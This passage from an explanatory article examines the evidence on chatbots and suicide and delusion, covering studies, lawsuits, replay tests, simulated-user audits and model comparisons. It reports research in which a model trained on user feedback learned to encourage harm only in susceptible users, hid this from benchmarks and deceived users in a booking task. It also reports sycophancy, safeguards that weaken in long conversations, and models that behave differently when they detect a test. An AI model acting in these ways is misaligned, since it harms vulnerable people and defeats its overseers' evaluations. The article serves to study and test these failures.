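Those two figures are compatible with very different rates among severely vulnerable users. Severe reality distortion would occur in about a quarter of their conversations (0.076 ÷ 0.3) if it happened only to them, but in 0.076% if it were unrelated to vulnerability. The study found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common as users' vulnerability increased. Among conversations with that potential, signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on bad advice also became more common.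 In this respect Claude resembles Model A more than Model B, although its failures were not confined to vulnerable users.

Programming conversations also lower the overall rate in the study. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. For relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. An average over all conversations therefore makes Claude look safer than it is for someone asking whether to leave a partner.

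The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's replies from the same text, so an upsetting conversation could push up both ratings. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would meet it except when the correct rating was "severe". The researchers also could not follow users from one conversation to the next, and they measured potential for harm much more than harm itself.

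Both sides in a lawsuit could cite the study's findings. Anthropic reports that users asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and usually accepted the answer, and it says they were not passive victims of manipulation. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. A company could use this to argue that users chose what they got. But Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with users too readily, and plaintiffs call this sycophancy a design defect. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but would not solve the whole problem.

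### Does chatbot use raise the risk of suicide?

Surveys are usually far too small to measure suicide itself. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* had 20,847 respondents, which is large for a survey, but at the national rate only about three of them would die by suicide in a year. Researchers therefore tend to study depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. In this survey, the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among people who used generative AI daily.

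A survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in late November 2026, found a stronger association. About a third had asked a chatbot for help with their mental health, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). Recent users had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depression and 1.88 times the odds of anxiety, according to the Ukrainian news report *Молодежь все чаще обращается к ИИ вместо психологов* (24tv.ua).

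As with loneliness in OpenAI's research, distress may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of the AI users in severe distress turned to AI for mental health support, compared with nearly a third of all users. Knowing which came first can help separate cause from effect. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. This finding supports the companies' account, though chatbots could still make the distress worse.

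Comparing people by how much they use a chatbot has the same difficulty. The survey of young adults found the association among daily users, past-month users and people who had ever used a chatbot. A daily user belongs to all three groups, so the finding is not evidence that more use does more harm. The length of a single conversation may be more informative, because the user is the same person throughout while the model's safeguards can weaken.

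In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in the review, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures probably overstate how often chatbots wrote such things, since the Stanford-led team found such replies after only 9.9% of suicidal disclosures, even in the logs of people who reported harm. Some teenagers may have counted role-play or misread a clumsy reply, and some give outrageous answers to surveys for fun. A sample of their answers would be worth checking against the chat logs.

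Collections of cases are even less useful for estimating risk. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, of which 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. People filled in the survey to report harm, so four in 185 is not the risk for chatbot users in general. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed press reports and warned that its findings about dependence rest on what journalists and relatives believed. Researchers can still use such collections to identify which harms to look for.

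Evidence that chatbots help people in crisis has similar weaknesses. 24tv.ua reports that in the young adults' survey, people who used chatbots for support were 50% more likely to turn to friends and 63% more likely to turn to family. This eases the worry that chatbots replace other people, but people who seek help from one source may also be more likely to seek it from others. The survey found no clear link between using chatbots for support and seeking professional help. The depression study cites an analysis of more than 3 million AI conversations in which brief use was associated with better well-being, while some people who used chatbots for long periods every day showed signs of dependence and saw less of other people.

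The guide *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) says that informal support from chatbots may have benefits, but warns that products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. None of these sources gives a count of suicides prevented.

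Researchers also lack basic facts about use. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study with 58 participants, describes the rate at which people intend to ask chatbots for this kind of help as unknown. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which combined Reddit posts with a survey, notes how little researchers know about people at risk of serious harm. We don't yet know whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

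### A better comparison

OpenAI could learn much more from its own records through a case-control study, a standard method for studying rare outcomes. Researchers would match each user who died by suicide with several users who wrote equally worrying messages in the same weeks but survived, then compare how many people in each group had received a harmful reply.

Suppose 30 of 100 users who died had received a harmful reply, compared with 40 of 400 who survived. The odds ratio is:

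(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (40 ÷ 360) ≈ 3.9

Because suicide is rare even among people in crisis, this is close to the ratio of the risks. The harmful replies would be associated with nearly four times the risk of death, well above the doubling that courts look for in statistical evidence. If only 10 of the 100 had received such a reply, the proportion would be the same in both groups, and the study would provide no evidence that the replies raised the risk.

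The matching is essential because someone closer to suicide may ask more dangerous questions and so get more dangerous answers. Even a careful match could miss differences that users never put into words. The researchers would also have to link chat records to death records, which would seriously intrude on privacy.

Researchers could also compare the same users before and after a change of model. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, many people began talking to a different model within days, while their histories stayed the same. A sudden fall in harmful replies would suggest that the model, rather than its users, had been causing them. A fall in suicide attempts among the same people would be better evidence, if someone could measure it.

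Sharma and colleagues' work shows how such a comparison can go wrong. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new models, because it took months and more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. Some ChatGPT users chose to keep using GPT-4o after August, and their attachment to it may be part of what made them different from other users.

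### The argument that eight cases share one product

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued in their petition that the first eight cases against OpenAI involved the same product, the same version of it (GPT-4o) and similar harms, all from April 2025 or later. These similarities suggest a single fault but don't prove that one explains every case.

The lawyers were arguing for coordination, which requires much less than a common cause. They relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), in which California's Court of Appeal favoured coordinating 600 breast implant cases involving several manufacturers, different designs and different injuries. The eight ChatGPT cases easily met that standard of similarity, whatever caused the harm.

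The way lawyers chose the cases also explains some of the similarity. The same two groups brought seven of the eight, and one of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, also helped prepare the original Raine complaint. They wrote in the petition that they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. Lawyers with that many possible clients will naturally start with those whose stories fit the legal theory they have already developed. Shared drafting probably explains the rest of the similarity.

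The fact that all eight cases involved GPT-4o is only weak evidence that the model raised the risk, because it was ChatGPT's default until August 2025. If 90% of the relevant conversations were with GPT-4o, and the model made no difference to the risk, the chance that eight independent cases would all involve it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If its share was only 50%, the chance falls to 0.4%, and the pattern would be much stronger evidence. The lawyers did not give GPT-4o's share. The same caution applies to the Stanford-led study, where most of the chats were also with GPT-4o.

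The description "the same version" is also doubtful. OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and Adam Raine died before the company released the overly agreeable update that it withdrew in late April 2025. The eight users may have talked to models that behaved noticeably differently.

Growth in the number of users could also explain the shared dates. The lawyers themselves say ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025, so the number of suicides among users would have risen even if the model had no effect. Troubling cases also occurred before April. Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025, and Michael Lines attempted suicide in March.

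The plaintiffs' lawyers claim "life-threatening risks to a significant percentage of the U.S. population". OpenAI's estimates don't support that claim about the overall rate, since about one in 670 weekly users shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the plaintiffs don't need a high overall rate to make their case. If ChatGPT failed 10% of the users who show these signs, its design would be very hard to defend, even if there were few of them.

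The similarity would be stronger evidence if it appeared in cases that nobody had chosen for being similar. An independent reader could start with the logs of everyone who approached the two firms, including people they turned away, without knowing which cases became lawsuits. If the same kinds of harmful reply kept appearing at the same stage of a crisis, selection by the lawyers could no longer explain the pattern. Showing how often GPT-4o responded that way would still require a comparison with other distressed users.

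## Testing the model for the alleged behaviour

A tester can give the model the same conversation from a chat log repeatedly and count how often it produces the harmful reply. Changing the user, the length of the conversation or the model version then helps to show what the reply depends on.

| Test | Result that suggests a disposition | Result that suggests chance or the user's steering |
|---|---|---|
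| Replay the log many times from a chosen point | The harmful reply comes back often | It almost never comes back, or only after one unusual message from the user |
| Vary the user's signs of vulnerability and keep the request the same | Replies get worse, or no more careful, as the signs increase | Replies get more careful as the signs increase |
| Run simulated users through long conversations | Many different users get harmful replies without pushing for them | Only users who push hard get one |
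| Give the same messages to several versions | One version fails far more often than the others | All versions fail about equally, so the messages may be hard for any model (or the versions share a fault) |

### A model that harmed only susceptible users

A model can learn to treat vulnerable users worse than other users without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such a model by rewarding Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, for positive feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one set-up, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

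The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from details of their background and encouraged only them, behaving properly with everyone else. When the researchers gave it two descriptions of one user that differed only in character traits, it encouraged only the susceptible version.

Standard benchmarks missed the harmful behaviour. After the model was trained on users of whom 2% were susceptible, its scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy set-up. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better there. In a separate ticket-booking task, though, the model had lied to users before filtering, and filtering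 taught it to talk them out of booking instead.

The experiment used small models and simulated feedback, so it is not evidence that GPT-4o singled anyone out. It does show that ordinary training can produce a model with a low rate of harm overall but a high rate for certain users, and that a good average score cannot rule out this pattern.

Five months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a similar reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

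OpenAI's tests before launching the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

This update seems to have made the model more agreeable to users in general, which probably helped OpenAI notice the change within days. If the model had become more agreeable only to people in crisis, an A/B test might never have revealed it. At the rate OpenAI estimates, about 150 of 100,000 test users would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, too few to change an average much.

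### Replaying the log

To test the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT offered to help write a farewell letter, a tester could give GPT-4o the chat log up to the message before the offer and collect 200 replies. If many made the same offer, the tester could edit the log and collect new replies to help find out why. The results below are invented.

| What the model receives | Replies out of 200 that make the offer |
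|---|---|
| The full log | 60 |
| The full log, with the chatbot's earlier harmful replies replaced by safe ones | 4 |
| The full log, without the user's attempts to get round refusals | 58 |
| Only the last message | 0 |

With these results, the model would be strongly disposed to make the offer in this kind of conversation, and a test of only the last message would miss it. The user's attempts to get round refusals would have made almost no difference, while the chatbot's own earlier replies would have mattered a great deal. If the second and third results were reversed, they would support OpenAI's account of misuse. If the full log produced the offer only once in 200 replies, the original offer would look like bad luck, although even that rate is worrying for a user who sends hundreds of messages a day.

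*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published equivalent. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 of the users whose logs the Stanford-led team had studied earlier. The model under test replied to each user message, and another model scored the reply. The researchers took each new prompt from the original log, so a bad reply could not affect later ones.

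GPT-4o did better in the replay than the chatbots in the original logs, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Replies in the researchers' "delusional" category fell from 86.2% to 50.3%, and replies that facilitated self-harm or violence fell from 11.7% to 6.7%.

The way the researchers chose the conversations would produce a fall like this anyway, so the fall does not prove that the original replies were flukes, although OpenAI could present it that way. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a delusional reply at each of 100 points in a log. If researchers keep only the 50 points where it did so, the original rate at those points is 100% and the replay rate will be about 50%, although the model is the same. Families sue over the worst replies, so a replay of the passages in a complaint would have the same bias. It is more useful to compare the replay rate with a safe model's rate than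 with the original rate, which will nearly always be higher in hand-picked passages.

The fall may have other causes too. Moore and colleagues point out that the original chats may have included system prompts (hidden instructions that a company gives the model), memories of other conversations and different versions of GPT-4o. They tested a version from November 2024, but OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Replaying Adam Raine's log fairly would require the version he was using on each date, its system prompt and its memory. Now that OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, the families would probably have to get these through discovery.

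Replaying a conversation without memory could make the model look safer than it was. In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A model may also behave differently if the text reveals that it is being tested. To protect participants, the Stanford-led researchers replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate chat. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the results will be too favourable. If it mistakes a real conversation for fiction, they could be too unfavourable. In its written reasoning, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba often justified its replies by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing. If the company makes that reasoning available, testers can search it for such remarks. They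 can also rerun some prompts with more natural names.

The researchers collected only one reply per prompt from each model, so their percentages are averages over many points in many conversations. A court would need several replies at each of the few points in dispute.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The admission is useful to the plaintiffs because it describes a tendency of the model and does not depend on any one user's chat log. OpenAI did not publish how often this degradation occurs or after how many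 messages.

The replay study measured something similar in GPT-5.4, a version from March 2026. After users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when it received only the short stretch of conversation, and in 41.1% when it also received the 350 messages that came before.

Failing to discourage self-harm is much less serious than encouraging it, and GPT-5.4 did not facilitate self-harm in any reply in the main test. Some of the failures may be replies to messages about something other than self-harm, because the researchers scored every reply in each stretch. But the rise came when the researchers added older messages, so it is hard to attribute to what the user had just written.

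Those older messages contained more of the user's delusions and more bad replies from the original chatbot, and either could influence the next reply. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of the earlier replies. After they adjusted for how often those replies had shown the same kind of behaviour, each extra 100 messages still reduced discouragement of harm by about four percentage points and increased delusional replies by about the same amount. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. GPT-5.4 was also continuing conversations that another model had begun, and might never have reached that point by itself.

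In its February 2026 update, OpenAI said it had new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. This suggests the company thinks it can test for the problem before a release.

### Changing the user but not the request

Suppose three users ask a chatbot the same question about the risks of a medicine. One says she is a nurse, one gives no personal details, and one has spent an hour describing how hopeless he feels. If the third user gets the most dangerous answer, the model responds badly to vulnerability. But a company cannot show that its model is safe just by showing that all three get the same answer, because information that is useful to a nurse may be dangerous to someone in crisis.

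*SAFE-Teen* (2026) applies this method to simulated teenagers. It keeps the details of each scenario fixed and varies how openly the teenager discloses a problem and how he reacts to refusals and to suggestions such as seeking support elsewhere. Varying disclosure can show whether a safeguard works only for users who are frank about their distress. Tests could also vary whether the user expresses delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites earlier studies in which delusional prompts were far more likely than others to draw inappropriate replies.

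In an audit titled *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the user's condition with the effect of the chatbot. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, and they counted how many refusals it took before the recommendations stopped.

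Every chatbot initially recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 then kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. When the user disclosed an intention to act, and not just a passive wish to be dead, the chatbots continued through only 1.26 more refusals. Every chatbot received the same script, so the user cannot explain the differences between them, and on this measure design mattered far more than how ill the user seemed.

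It is less clear which design is safer. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its replies. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They also found that chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone who would otherwise be alone, but it resembles the behaviour alleged by the Raines, who complain that ChatGPT took the place of other people.

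The audit tested the models without system prompts, memory or external safety layers, and the user declined in the same words every time. It is good evidence about the models, but the apps people use may behave differently.

### Simulated users

To see where a conversation leads, researchers often have one language model act as the chatbot and another play the user, since a script cannot respond to what the chatbot writes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested six products this way through their public interfaces, so the tests included whatever instructions and safety layers the companies had added. The team, mostly from Singapore's media regulator, created six simulated users, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. Each appeared either with suicidal thoughts or with a suicide plan. The researchers collected 960 conversations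 of 20 turns and had GPT-5.4 flag any harmful behaviour in each reply.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

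On Character.AI, the friend and the bully did almost equally badly, and the therapist did worst of all. This points to something the three characters share, such as the underlying model or the app's own instructions, although Character.AI might want to blame the character that a user had chosen. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harmful replies, so a chatbot's ability to recognise danger was not enough to prevent them.

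Six experts reviewed the study's definitions of harmful behaviour, but the researchers do not report checking GPT-5.4's labels against human readings of the conversations. The flags range from minimising a problem to giving instructions, so the same number of flags can reflect very different levels of harm. Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' harm "crisis-agnostic", which is hard to reconcile with their finding that Replika's average rose from 6 flags for users with suicidal thoughts to 18 for users with a plan. They simulated no users who were well, so they cannot tell whether the apps treat people in crisis worse than anybody else. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chats, so the simulated teenagers presumably used accounts that real teenagers should not have.

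Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations across dozens of models, covering users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. This resembles one of the Raines' most serious allegations and suggests that this failure was not limited to Adam's conversations or to GPT-4o.

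The value of these results depends on whether the simulated users behave like real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users tend not to cause the friction that real users do. It warns that such tests could therefore be too optimistic. However, the conversations it studied were about practical tasks. A simulated user instructed to become steadily more suicidal could make a test too pessimistic, because many real people calm down or change the subject.

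Clinicians can help by writing the simulated users' profiles and judging the conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a psychologist and two counsellors each rated 90 simulated conversations without knowing which model was responding. The simulated users differed in their level of risk and in how openly they disclosed it, and some were not at risk. Without users who were not at risk, a chatbot that treated everyone as suicidal would get a perfect score.

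The length of the tests is also a problem. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises existing test designs because they cannot detect cumulative deterioration. Twenty turns may be enough to find an immediate failure, but Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months.

### Comparing versions

When several models receive the same messages, differences in their replies must come from the models or from chance. The replay study makes this comparison for 18 set-ups, some of which appear below. Each figure is the share of replies that showed the behaviour.

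| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o endorsed delusions about 30 times as often as GPT-5.4 did in response to the same users. This weakens the argument that any chatbot would have endorsed these users' delusions.

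The result for GPT-4 Turbo may be more useful in court. The version tested dates from April 2024, a month before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and it endorsed delusions half as often as GPT-4o. Plaintiffs who blame ChatGPT for delusions could argue that OpenAI already had a safer model in this respect, without relying on anything it built later. The comparison is less helpful to families in the suicide cases, because GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm less often than GPT-4o.

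Other tests also suggest that models need not reinforce delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) concluded that all the models it tested tended to perpetuate them. But *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (April 2026) called such reinforcement "a preventable alignment failure" because some models resisted it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), which appears to summarise the same study, lists Claude and GPT-5.2 as safer and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini as often reinforcing delusions.

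OpenAI's own comparisons support the same conclusion. The company found 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In October 2025, it reported that a further update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. In another post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called these cases rare.

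A more recent change gives the model short summaries of earlier signs of danger. OpenAI reports that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, this improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they probably contain some mistakes. OpenAI produced all of these figures using tests it designed. They broadly agree with the independent results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but outsiders cannot check the size of the improvements.

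The September 2026 audit included five pairs of consecutive model versions, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol was still recommending it after ten refusals in 54.7% of conversations, compared with 26.0% for GPT-6 Sol. Both Claude pairs started near zero, so their declines were tiny. The audit cannot explain the change, which may partly reflect a deliberate effort to make the models sound less repetitive. The change is still a reason to test each release separately, and for courts to be wary if a company offers good results for its current model as evidence about an older one.

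### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a company tests its model in 300 simulated crises and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If a company runs about 300 tests without a failure, it can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out a rate of 1%. (The highest remaining rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.) Among 1.2 million people in crisis (OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of 800 million weekly users), a 1% rate would mean 12,000 failures a week. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and even then up to 120 people a week could get a harmful reply.

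The calculation assumes 300 independent tests that resemble real crises. Running ten scenarios thirty times each is a much weaker test than running 300 different scenarios once. If a model always fails in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, ten scenarios will miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), however often the tester repeats them.

The published studies also have few independent samples. GPT-5.4 scored zero for facilitating self-harm across about 200 replies, but even if those replies were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The replies were not independent, because they came from the logs of only five people. In the September audit, each chatbot had 150 conversations but only 15 different opening messages.

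*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes an alternative to running more tests, which is to use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict what will happen with many more. The method takes the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, which can be tiny, and tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of a million prompts would have a 1 in 10 chance, and a company could predict this even if it had not observed any harmful replies.

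The forecast works only if the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. A million questions about homework and coding would reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a teenager who has been confiding in it for months. Testers can also search for conversations that make a model fail, which is often the quickest way to find a fault. But the failure rate in such a search does not show how often the model fails with real users, and a plaintiff who relied on it would still have to show that people in distress write anything similar.
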